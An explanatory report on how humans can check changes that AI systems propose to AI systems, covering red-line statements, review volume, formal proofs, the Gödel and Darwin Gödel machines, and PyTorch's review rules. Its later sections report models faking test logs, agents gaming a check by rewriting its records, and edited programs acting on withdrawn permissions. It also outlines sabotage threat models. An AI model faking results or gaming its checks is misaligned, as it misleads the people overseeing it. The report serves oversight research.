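# Requiring AI systems to make their proposed changes to AI checkable by humans

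## What it takes to approve a change that an AI proposes to an AI

AI companies now use AI systems to write much of the code, and devise some of the training methods, for later AI systems. The usual safeguard is for a person to review what the AI proposes and accept or reject it. This works only as well as the person can tell a good change from a bad one, so researchers, software maintainers and policy groups have asked that AI systems submit their changes in a form that people can check.

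A change to an AI system is an edit to its code, training data, reward, training method, the program that runs around it, or its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* similarly describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI improves its own architecture, training process or underlying code, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements, though a single change can be more modest than that.

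Suppose an AI rewrites the code that feeds examples to a model during training, so that the run finishes sooner. The reviewer, the person or system that decides whether to accept the change, gets a diff, which lists the lines added, removed or altered. The reviewer then has to work out whether the new code still feeds the model the same examples.

Training data is hard to check because there is so much of it. An AI might write ten thousand worked solutions to mathematics problems for the next model to learn from. If five of them are faulty, a reviewer who reads two hundred at random has only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the faulty ones.

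The length of a diff is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. Suppose an AI proposes a change to a coding model's reward, which is the score each output gets in training and which the model learns to raise. Under the change, the model would earn a point each time its program passes the tests. The diff might be a single line, and most reviewers would find it sensible, but the model can also earn the point by writing programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers.

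### The demand for human approval

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would bar any AI from copying or improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that builds its successor as well as one that edits itself. The statement came from the second IDAIS meeting, which brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Beijing for two days in March 2024. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) by FAR.AI, a research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI.

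The wording requires human assistance as well as approval. On a plain reading, it would not be enough for a person to sign off at the end of a process that machines ran from start to finish. Under another red line in the same statement, no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. The two red lines belong together because a person whom the AI has misled is not approving the actual change.

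The statement does not say what a person must know before their approval counts. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The paper came from a workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policymaking. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe before AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. It sets that point at when giving up AI agents would reduce a lab's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. To meet this recommendation, developers must "fully understand" the facts of how a model came about, not just know them. They also should not let AI systems assess safety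 evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

Such strictness is meant to guard against sabotage. Clymer and colleagues think it plausible that an agent with its own goals could plant knowledge or goals in synthetic training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or slip bugs into code. These are risk scenarios, and the paper's thresholds are not binding. But the scenarios affect how a reviewer should treat an explanation, because the agent that wrote a harmful change would usually write the explanation too.

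### How much there is to review

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), gives figures on the company's own coding. As of May 2026, Claude, the company's family of models, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

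Anthropic attaches caveats to both figures. The 80% is probably too low, because the method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no human typed. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks even that is somewhat high.

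For review, however, the number of lines is close to the right measure of the work involved, because somebody has to read them whether or not they are productive. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It also expects that once AI-written code is as good as its engineers' own, they will stop writing code and only review it.

How near that point is depends on what "good" means. Anthropic distinguishes code that works from code that another engineer can understand and build on. It measures the first by Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which reached 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results. For the second, it has the impressions of its staff, many of whom think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly level, though not all agree. The evidence is therefore weaker on legibility, the degree to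 which a reviewer can follow an output well enough to notice its errors.

Anthropic has responded to the volume of proposed changes by adding an automated Claude reviewer, which checks them for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, before they reached users.

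Catching a third of the bugs would have been a real gain, since the engineers had missed them, but the other two thirds would still have gone through. The post does not give the number of sound changes that the tool would have flagged by mistake. Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the exercise is little help in estimating how well Claude finds faults in its own code, where author and reviewer may share blind spots.

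### What a submission can contain

The submission is the proposed change and everything else the AI author gives the reviewer. Its form can make the reviewer's work easier in several ways. People with different concerns have asked for these, not as parts of a single plan.

The simplest way to make a large change checkable is to split it into small diffs that each do one thing, so that the reviewer can accept or reject each one. In their rules on AI-written code, the maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, ask for small, ordered changes and want a human to answer for them. A submission can also include a rationale, the author's account of what the change does and why. Software developers already expect a description with a pull request, the standard way to propose a change to a shared codebase.

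Tests and proofs provide evidence about a change that doesn't depend on trusting its author. A test runs the changed system on chosen cases and compares the results with the correct ones. A proof shows by logic that the change has some property in every case covered by the proof's assumptions. The Beijing scientists said developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines, and named rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do it. A later statement from the same series of dialogues, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers show this to their domestic authorities. Both statements concern whole systems, so applying the idea to a single change goes beyond what they propose. Tests and proofs also need a specification, a precise statement of what the change must achieve, and are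 only as good as that specification. In the reward example above, every test could pass while the model learned to cheat.

A developer can train the AI to produce work that a weaker reviewer can follow. OpenAI researchers have tried this. Such training can reduce the AI's accuracy somewhat, a loss known as the legibility tax.

Methods for checking proposed changes have two goals, which the theory of proofs calls completeness and soundness. A method is complete to the extent that it accepts correct changes, and sound to the extent that it rejects incorrect ones, even those designed to be convincing. Either goal is easy to achieve alone, because a reviewer could be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything.

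### What an approval is worth

In an invented example, an AI proposes 1,000 changes, 980 good and 20 bad. A reviewer who relies on a check approves 95% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. A reviewer who relies instead on the AI's persuasive explanations approves 99% of the good changes and 60% of the bad ones.

| | Check | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted, of 980 | 931 | 970 |
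| Good changes rejected | 49 | 10 |
| Bad changes accepted, of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Bad changes rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Bad share of all accepted changes | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 947 | 978 |

With the explanation, the reviewer approves three times as many bad changes, but also delays fewer good ones and makes more correct decisions overall. A busy organisation would notice those two improvements first. But when bad changes are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how readily the reviewer agrees. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 changes without reading them would make 980 correct decisions, more than the reviewer makes with the explanation.

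An approval should shift anyone's opinion of a change only to the extent that good changes are more likely than bad ones to be approved. Before review, there are 49 good changes for every bad one. A good change is 4.75 times as likely as a bad one to pass the check (95% against 20%), so there are about 233 good changes for every bad one among those that pass. When reviewers approve a change because the explanation persuades them, the ratio is only 1.65, which gives about 81 good changes for every bad one. If explanations persuaded reviewers equally often for good and bad changes, the figure would stay at 49 and the approval would carry no information, however carefully the reviewer had read.

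With the check, reviewers send back 39 more good changes than with the explanation and stop 8 more bad ones. Sending back about five good changes to stop each extra bad one is worthwhile if the bad change would corrupt a training run, but not if it would only misalign a button. With eight times as many changes to review, 32 bad ones would get past the check and 96 past the explanation at the same rates, and those rates could worsen as reviewers hurry.

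### What law and company policy require

American law does not require developers to measure any of this. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that no explainability or testing requirements applied to AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He did not want any imposed at that time, because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. But they let the developer choose the safeguards and, as Ball pointed out, provide no way to verify that developers follow their own plans. He favoured having independent expert bodies verify this, roughly as auditors check company accounts.

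In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. They want companies to publish, among other things, how often humans review or intervene in each type of task delegated to AI, though they would not make this a legal duty. A review rate would be a start, but it would show only how often people looked, not how well they separated good changes from bad. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that no systematic reporting exists on the share of AI research that is automated, or on how much AI-generated ideas contribute to model improvements. They already treat research agents as a security problem because the agents have an insider's access to a lab's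 code, data and models, so anyone who compromises one could subtly influence future systems.

Proposals for stronger rules multiplied in the autumn of 2026. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). California's governor recommended giving the state authority to cap how much computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. None of the governor's recommendations was law yet, and the legislature was due back on 7 December (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described US legislation as largely stalled.

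*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the Greek news outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Amodei presents the wait partly as a way to keep humans active in development and to allow longer safety tests. It would give reviewers more time, which they seem to need, judging by Anthropic's own account of its review bottleneck, but it would not by itself make an AI's changes easier to follow.

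## Proof or tests before a self-change: the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The strictest rule for accepting a change is to require a mathematical proof that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program around this rule. In 2025 another group introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also rewrites itself but judges changes by scores on coding problems instead of proofs. Neither design waits for a person to approve each change, so the decision depends on the evidence the system produces.

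### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine runs a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for ways to rewrite the whole program, including the searcher itself. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

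The machine starts with axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. Besides the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, there are axioms about:

- the hardware, describing how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the environment, describing whatever the designer knows about how the world responds to the machine's outputs, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions;
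- rewards and costs, including the cost of the computing time that the machine spends on its search;
- the machine's own starting program, which is not circular, because a program can contain instructions that print its own text;
- utility, the quantity that the machine must maximise.

Schmidhuber allows any utility function that a designer can write down formally. His main example is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

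u(s, Env) = E( r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T), given s and Env )

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value.

The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. It gives each one a share of the running time according to a probability fixed in advance, which can favour short programs, and doubles the allowance with every round. These programs can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine observes in its own memory. They also propose a replacement for the machine's current program. The search succeeds when a proof ends with what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

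u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep running the old program at time t₁)

The machine then checks that it still has time to switch at t₁ and, if so, hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything that came before it, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its old program, it continues to search and might find a better rewrite later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the search would produce. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is based on this and holds for any formal utility function, as long as the axioms are consistent. He calls the resulting rewrites "globally optimal", but the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would go on to find from these axioms. It also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

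The proof must also account for later rewrites, because utility is measured over the machine's whole remaining life. A human reviewer who approves one change at a time has no such assurance about how the changed system will modify itself next. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

### Why a checked proof needs no trust in its author

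To check a formal proof, one confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. In the Gödel machine, the searcher systematically tries out programs that produce proofs. These programs need no understanding, and their proofs give as strong a guarantee as a mathematician's would. Schmidhuber points out that checking a proof is also quick compared with searching for one.

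A persuasive rationale would not help an AI that wanted to get a flaw past such a check. The check is sound if the axioms are true, but it is far from complete, because it rejects good rewrites that nobody has proved good.

A proof checker has already caught an error in work produced with AI help. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) used AI to help draft *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a paper on self-improving coding agents. They checked its algebra with Lean, a proof checker, to guard against derivations the AI had made up. They had conjectured that choosing the best of several agents' answers could beat the best single agent, but the work in Lean produced a counterexample they had missed. They stress that Lean could not check their modelling assumptions, which in their view matter most.

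The Gödel machine has the same weak point. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and carry it out. If the utility function omits something people care about, a rewrite that destroys it can still satisfy the target theorem.

### Why proofs of improvement are so hard to find

Schmidhuber accepted that many improvements have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this because humans cannot do much about an unprovable improvement either. However, engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

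Some useful proofs are easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of a subroutine that could run twice as fast. Over a long life, the gain will clearly outweigh the brief time needed to install the faster version, so the machine can prove the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either option. Similarly, for the AI-written data loader in the previous section, a reviewer could ask for a proof that the new code delivers the same examples in the same order.

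Most changes to AI systems have a less definite purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run code. The tool seems obviously useful, but if it was designed for one setup, it may confuse an agent that works in another. The effect depends on how the model was trained and what task it is doing.

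Proving that a change will help is hard mainly because nobody has a good set of axioms for the tasks the agent will meet, or a short argument that leads from billions of learned numbers to success on those tasks. The calculations inside the model are less of an obstacle, since hardware axioms could describe them exactly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

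### Proving something narrower

A proof can still be useful if it shows only that a change preserves one important property. The developer would write the specification, the AI would submit code with a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker would accept or reject the submission.

Developers can precisely specify many valuable properties that are much narrower than safety. For example, a data loader should deliver every example exactly once, and an agent should not act on a permission that someone has withdrawn. This is the reply to the usual objection that nobody can write a specification for a good or safe AI system. However, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) note in *VeruSAGE-Bench* that a verifier can establish that code meets its specification but not that the specification matches what the user wants.

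A proof of this kind can cover every change an AI might make, not just the one it has submitted. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) studies tiny programs that an automated procedure may repair. In the smallest case, the program has four true-or-false inputs. One operator combines the first two, another combines the last two, and an AND joins the results. The procedure may set each of the first two operators to AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true), but it may not change the final AND.

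Suppose the first two inputs are true and the last two are false. All three operators return false when both inputs are false, so the AND at the top receives a false and the whole program returns false. No permitted edit can make it return true for these inputs, however capable or ill-intentioned the editor is. Lu's experiments used simple search procedures and no neural network, so they show that such guarantees are possible but not that they would be easy to obtain for an AI lab's code.

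### How well models write proofs for real software

Yang and colleagues tested models on software of realistic size. They took 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in the programming language Rust, including an operating system, a memory allocator and storage software. Human experts had already proved parts of these systems correct with Verus, a verification tool. The researchers removed these proofs, left the specifications in place, and asked the models to write new proofs. The models worked as coding agents and could run Verus repeatedly to see what was still wrong.

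| Model and task set | Tasks proved | Average time per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, all 849 tasks | 17% | 3.3 min | $0.80 |
| GPT-5, all 849 tasks | 50% | 3.7 min | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 849 tasks | 81% | 7.2 min | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, all 849 tasks | 94% | 15.3 min | $13.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 460 tasks without lemmas | 57% | 10.9 min | $10.80 |
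| Claude Opus 4.5, 460 tasks without lemmas | 87% | 30.8 min | $52.00 |

Memory of published proofs does not explain the high scores. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from the operating system, which was not public when the models were trained. The models also completed 33 proofs in an operating system project that human experts had not yet finished. All the models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

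The last two rows are closer to what an AI would face with new code. In the ordinary tasks, the models could see the lemmas human experts had used, intermediate results that break a long proof into manageable steps. Without them, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks from the hardest project, at an average of $96 each. It spent more than $500 on one task from that project and failed. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to re-verify a function each time someone edits it.

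A reviewer would learn little from reading the proofs. Where Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, it added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for the human experts, and some of its lines were unnecessary. It often guessed which lines were needed and ran Verus to check, and its first attempt was correct in only 3% of tasks. The guarantee is still just as strong, because the reviewer relies on Verus's check and does not need to follow the proof.

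The reviewer does need to understand the specification. The average task had 498 lines of specification and 402 lines of everything else, including the executable code. Functions in one system presumably share much of their specification, so a reviewer would not have to start over for each one. Humans wrote all the specifications in the benchmark. If an AI wrote both the specification and the code, it could make the same mistake in both, and Verus would accept the result.

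An AI could also change what it has to prove. Verus lets a developer mark a function as correct without proving it, and the researchers used this feature for all the code outside the function under test. They told the models not to cheat and gave them a separate checker meant to ensure that the task stayed unchanged. A reviewer who accepts AI-written proofs would need a similar safeguard that the AI cannot edit.

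### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues required experimental evidence instead of proof. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves a coding agent made of a language model and the Python code around it. It changes only the code, such as the agent's tools and the steps it follows, and keeps the model's weights fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

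The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that have high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance of being picked.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
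4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase.

A child that scores below its parent therefore still stays in the archive, and other agents can descend from it. The best agent in the main run had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. The researchers kept weak agents on purpose, because a change that doesn't help at first may make a later improvement possible.

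After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming issues from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and have another model choose the best. A version in which the original agent made all the modifications soon stopped improving. A version without an archive also soon stopped improving, because it could build only on the latest agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder.

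The best evidence that these gains were real comes from conditions the search had never used. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent's code solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved code solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Tricks that worked on only one benchmark would probably not have carried over so well.

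But the scores from the search itself could overstate the improvement. The agent gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, rising from 14% to 38%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The original agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier. Choosing the highest scorer among 80 agents tends to favor one that was partly lucky, and the agents had also studied their own attempts at those tasks.

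For this reason, Lu asks for more than a higher score as evidence that a successor is better. The developer should limit the chance of wrongly selecting a successor over the whole series of attempts. Lu's method compares the old and new versions directly on fresh tests and includes a separately justified allowance for the difference between the tests and real use.

Scores are also too noisy to show whether most individual changes helped. The system usually tested a promising agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. An agent that could solve half of all such tasks would score at least four tasks above or below 30 on more than a third of random samples of that size, so a modest improvement or fault could easily go unnoticed.

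The benchmark measures how well an agent codes today, whereas the Gödel machine's utility function includes the value of all the machine's later changes to itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also modify itself better, since self-modification is a coding task. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is intended to measure the ability to self-modify more directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a score for a clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants.

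### When the author can tamper with the evidence

Language models sometimes fake test results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context became very long, it would write a fake log of tests it had never run and report that they had all passed.

The researchers then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this fault. They added special markers to the log whenever an agent used a tool, and checked for the same markers in the model's own text, which would mean that it had imitated a tool instead of using one. Agents scored higher for using their tools and for producing no imitations. After 150 rounds, one agent had a perfect score of 2 and another had 1.67.

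The researchers also report a case of "objective hacking", in which an agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem. The check relied on records that passed through the agent's own software, which the agent could rewrite. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible.

A developer who hides the check also withholds feedback that helps an author fix mistakes. In Lu's experiments with eight-input programs, a procedure that received a failing case after each wrong attempt needed about 10 calls to the checker on average, while one that received only notice of the failure needed 1,094. The feedback was harmless there because the checker tried all 256 possible inputs, which amounts to a proof that any program that passes is correct. Real software has far too many possible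 inputs to test them all, so an author who sees the tests can learn to pass only those tests.

Tests are evidence independent of the author only if the reviewer runs them on a system that the author cannot alter. A test log submitted with the change is a claim by the author, much like a rationale. The same caution applies to tests that the author chose. In one of the most productive changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the agent wrote a new editing tool and five tests for it. Those tests can show that the tool does what the agent intended, but not that the agent thought of everything that could go wrong.

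### What passing the tests establishes

Suppose new code passes 300 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet. If it failed in 1% of those situations, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. Passing is therefore good evidence against common failures. It is little evidence against a failure that occurs once in ten thousand cases, and no evidence about situations outside the pool from which the tests were drawn, where an author could deliberately hide a fault.

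*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies what happens when the situation changes after the tests. In its example, an agent checks whether it has permission before every protected action. To make the agent more efficient, an AI rewrites it to store the answer and check again only when the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, gets a new version number. The rewritten program passes every test. Later, the service starts to allow delegated permissions, which someone further up the chain can withdraw without changing the version number. The rewritten program continues to act on permissions that have been withdrawn, while the original remains correct because it checks each time.

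The researchers had three models, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly edit programs of this kind to make them cheaper. This produced 72 edit histories, 24 for each model. For four rounds, new programs had to pass the full set of tests. The researchers then added a rule about permissions that none of the tests had covered. Under the new rule, 22 of the 24 programs from GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Those from Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to do work that they were allowed to do. The programs from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did the original programs in every history.

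The tests had given the right answer to a question that was now out of date. Updating the tests was not enough to solve the problem, because something still had to act on the results. In a further 48 histories, the researchers ran the edits through existing self-improvement software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. They compared what happened when the archive kept its old scores with what happened when it tested its programs again under the new rule. After 60 edits, the results were:

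| | Old scores kept | Scores refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs, updated tests | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Fully correct programs, updated tests | 7 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Unsafe programs, new combinations of events | 25 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Fully correct programs, new combinations of events | 6 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 histories with an unsafe program, the archive already contained a correct one, but the old scores ranked the unsafe program higher. Refreshing the scores fixed this, although the last two rows show that even the updated tests missed some errors.

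A rejection does not necessarily stop a bad program either. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair 42 programs that had already failed. In 14 cases, the tests rejected the program in use and both of the model's proposals. A rule that keeps the current program when nothing passes left all 14 unsafe programs running, while a rule that returns to the original program made all 14 cases safe. An organisation that reviews AI changes needs to decide in advance what will run if a reviewer rejects a change.

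The AI's changes were still useful with these precautions. Full testing from the start, or a return to an earlier program that passed the current tests, led to final programs that were fully correct and cost on average more than 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests. The study covers only small authorisation tasks, and assumes that the original program is correct and that people supply the right rules.

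A proof would not have prevented the original failure, because its assumptions would have gone out of date in the same way. But to prove the more efficient program safe, its author would have had to state in the specification the assumption that a permission cannot change while the version number stays the same. An engineer who introduced delegated permissions could have found that assumption there, whereas a passed test does not list the conditions it relied on.

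### Keeping a record of self-changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's ancestry and code changes, so a person can trace a fault to the edit that introduced it or restore an earlier version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored their changes, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. But they warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic too complex for people to understand. The record would then be less useful, even though it would still be complete.

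The record can show a difference that scores alone would not explain. In the main run, two agents tried to build a better editing tool. One version replaced every occurrence of a piece of text. The other made a replacement only if the text occurred exactly once, which prevents accidental edits elsewhere in the file. A programmer can see this difference in the diffs within minutes.

Companies' safety assessments may miss changes to the software around a model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that safety frameworks tie new assessments to training, so a developer could rewrite this software between assessments without triggering a new one. They propose an experiment to measure how much such rewrites can improve an AI system, but have not run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is already a reason for concern, since it more than doubled an agent's SWE-bench score without changing the model's weights.

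A record is also useful only if it matches the system that is running. Software developers can confirm this with reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants to extend the practice to AI systems, including ones that rewrite their own training code. This is difficult because the trained weights can depend on random numbers, the type of chip and the order in which parallel calculations finish. Researchers have reproduced some smaller models exactly, but checking a large language model this way would mean paying to train it again.

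The AI must also be unable to alter the record. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change the code that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as making the self-modification procedure itself editable. If that procedure also keeps the record, the AI that makes a change can alter the record too.

### Which faults each check can exclude

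The data loader example shows the limits. Suppose the reviewer receives a proof that the new code delivers every training example exactly once, and also runs the code on a sample of files.

| Fault in the new data loader | Proof of "every example exactly once" | Tests on sample files |
|---|---|---|
| It drops the last example in every file | Excluded | Very likely caught |
| It drops an example only when a file has one rare length | Excluded | Usually missed |
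| It delivers similar examples together, and the model learns less well | Not excluded, since the specification does not mention order | Missed, unless someone trains a model and measures the result |
| Files later arrive in a format that nobody expected | Not excluded, but the specification may reveal the broken assumption | Missed until someone adds new tests |
| The AI claims to have run a check that it never ran | Excluded if the reviewer runs the proof checker | Excluded if the reviewer runs the tests |

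Proof is most valuable against rare or deliberately hidden faults in code with a precise purpose. Tests can detect problems that nobody thought to specify, if the tests resemble real use closely enough to trigger them. A developer can use both, and a proof may be worth the effort for code that handles permissions or training data.

Proof is much less useful for a new training method, because the method is meant to make a model better and nobody can fully specify what "better" means. The developer has to train a model and measure it, and some effects of the change may not show up in any test.

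## Small, ordered changes with a responsible human: PyTorch's rules for AI-written code

When neither a proof nor a test can settle whether a change is good, someone has to read it. PyTorch's maintainers have begun to write rules for reviewing AI-written code. Many developers use PyTorch to build and train neural networks. It carries out a model's matrix calculations and works out how each weight should change during training, so a fault in its code can affect any model trained with it.

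The rules come from *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026* (PyTorch, 2026). One member of the team put it together after a meeting about PyTorch's compiler and describes it as "half descriptive, half prescriptive". Some of the team already worked this way, and the author wanted the others to do the same. The playbook therefore doesn't show how many people follow the rules, and it gives no figures on the faults the rules catch.

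### Reading and owning every line

Many of PyTorch's pull requests now come from AI. When AI writes code that a person would otherwise have written, the playbook requires the person submitting the change to read every line and take responsibility for it. A second person still reviews the change.

Code has become cheap to produce while reviewers' time has not, so most of the new duties fall on the submitter:

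- Keep cosmetic edits, such as new names or formatting, apart from semantic edits, which alter what the program does. An AI can do the separating.
- If a pull request is large, give it a sensible order and write down in what order to read it.
- Write down what the intended reviewer needs to know. An AI-written description is good for completeness, but the model probably doesn't know what this reviewer already knows.
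- Answer a reviewer's questions in person. An agent may make the small fixes that a reviewer asks for, but the submitter must read each fix and check that it deals with the comment.

Suppose an AI renames a variable in 300 places and, in the same diff, changes one "less than" to "less than or equal to". The reviewer has to find one important line among 301. If the submitter follows the first rule and separates the two edits, a simple tool can confirm that the first contains only renaming, and the reviewer can focus on the changed comparison. A reading order also helps, because a reviewer who has seen the definition of a new data format can judge the code that uses it. Neither helps much if the submitter's description does not match the code, a problem the next section discusses.

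The playbook sets no maximum size for a change, but it has a rule for people who use agents to produce many pull requests at once, such as fixes for a list of old bugs. The team should first agree that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time, and whoever runs the agents does the initial reviews.

### Code that nobody has read

PyTorch does not accept unreviewed AI code into its main repository, but the team experiments with such code in separate repositories, where mistakes matter less. Even there, a named person is responsible for the code and reviews its overall design, and an AI reviewer checks it for things like security. A human designs the interface between the unreviewed component and everything else, so that the team could throw the component away and rewrite it.

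According to the playbook, the PyTorch team is willing to consider merging a component's code without review if the component's output can be checked, though it has no precedent for this yet. The code would be merged together with a verifier, a smaller, human-reviewed program that accepts or rejects each result.

A small verifier can check a matrix product computed by an unreviewed program. Suppose the program returns C as the product of two matrices, A and B. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a randomised test called Freivalds' check. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, calculates A(Br), and compares it with Cr. The two results always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

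If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number. Switching the matching entry of r between zero and one changes that row's total, so the check can miss the error with at most one of the two settings. Ten checks with fresh random columns would miss a wrong answer less than one time in a thousand. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, each check takes a few million steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about a billion. AI software rounds its numbers, so a practical verifier would have to tolerate small differences and could miss errors of that size.

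Such a verifier checks only the answer, so unreviewed code could return a correct product and also delete a file or interfere with the verifier. A developer would have to run the code where it can't do either, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluators had to keep their checking code away from the agents.

### Accepting low-risk changes automatically

PyTorch also plans an open-source version of RADAR, Meta's internal system for estimating the risk of code changes and automatically approving the safest ones. The playbook describes RADAR's approvals as good but gives no error rate. The stated aim is to remove delay for changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

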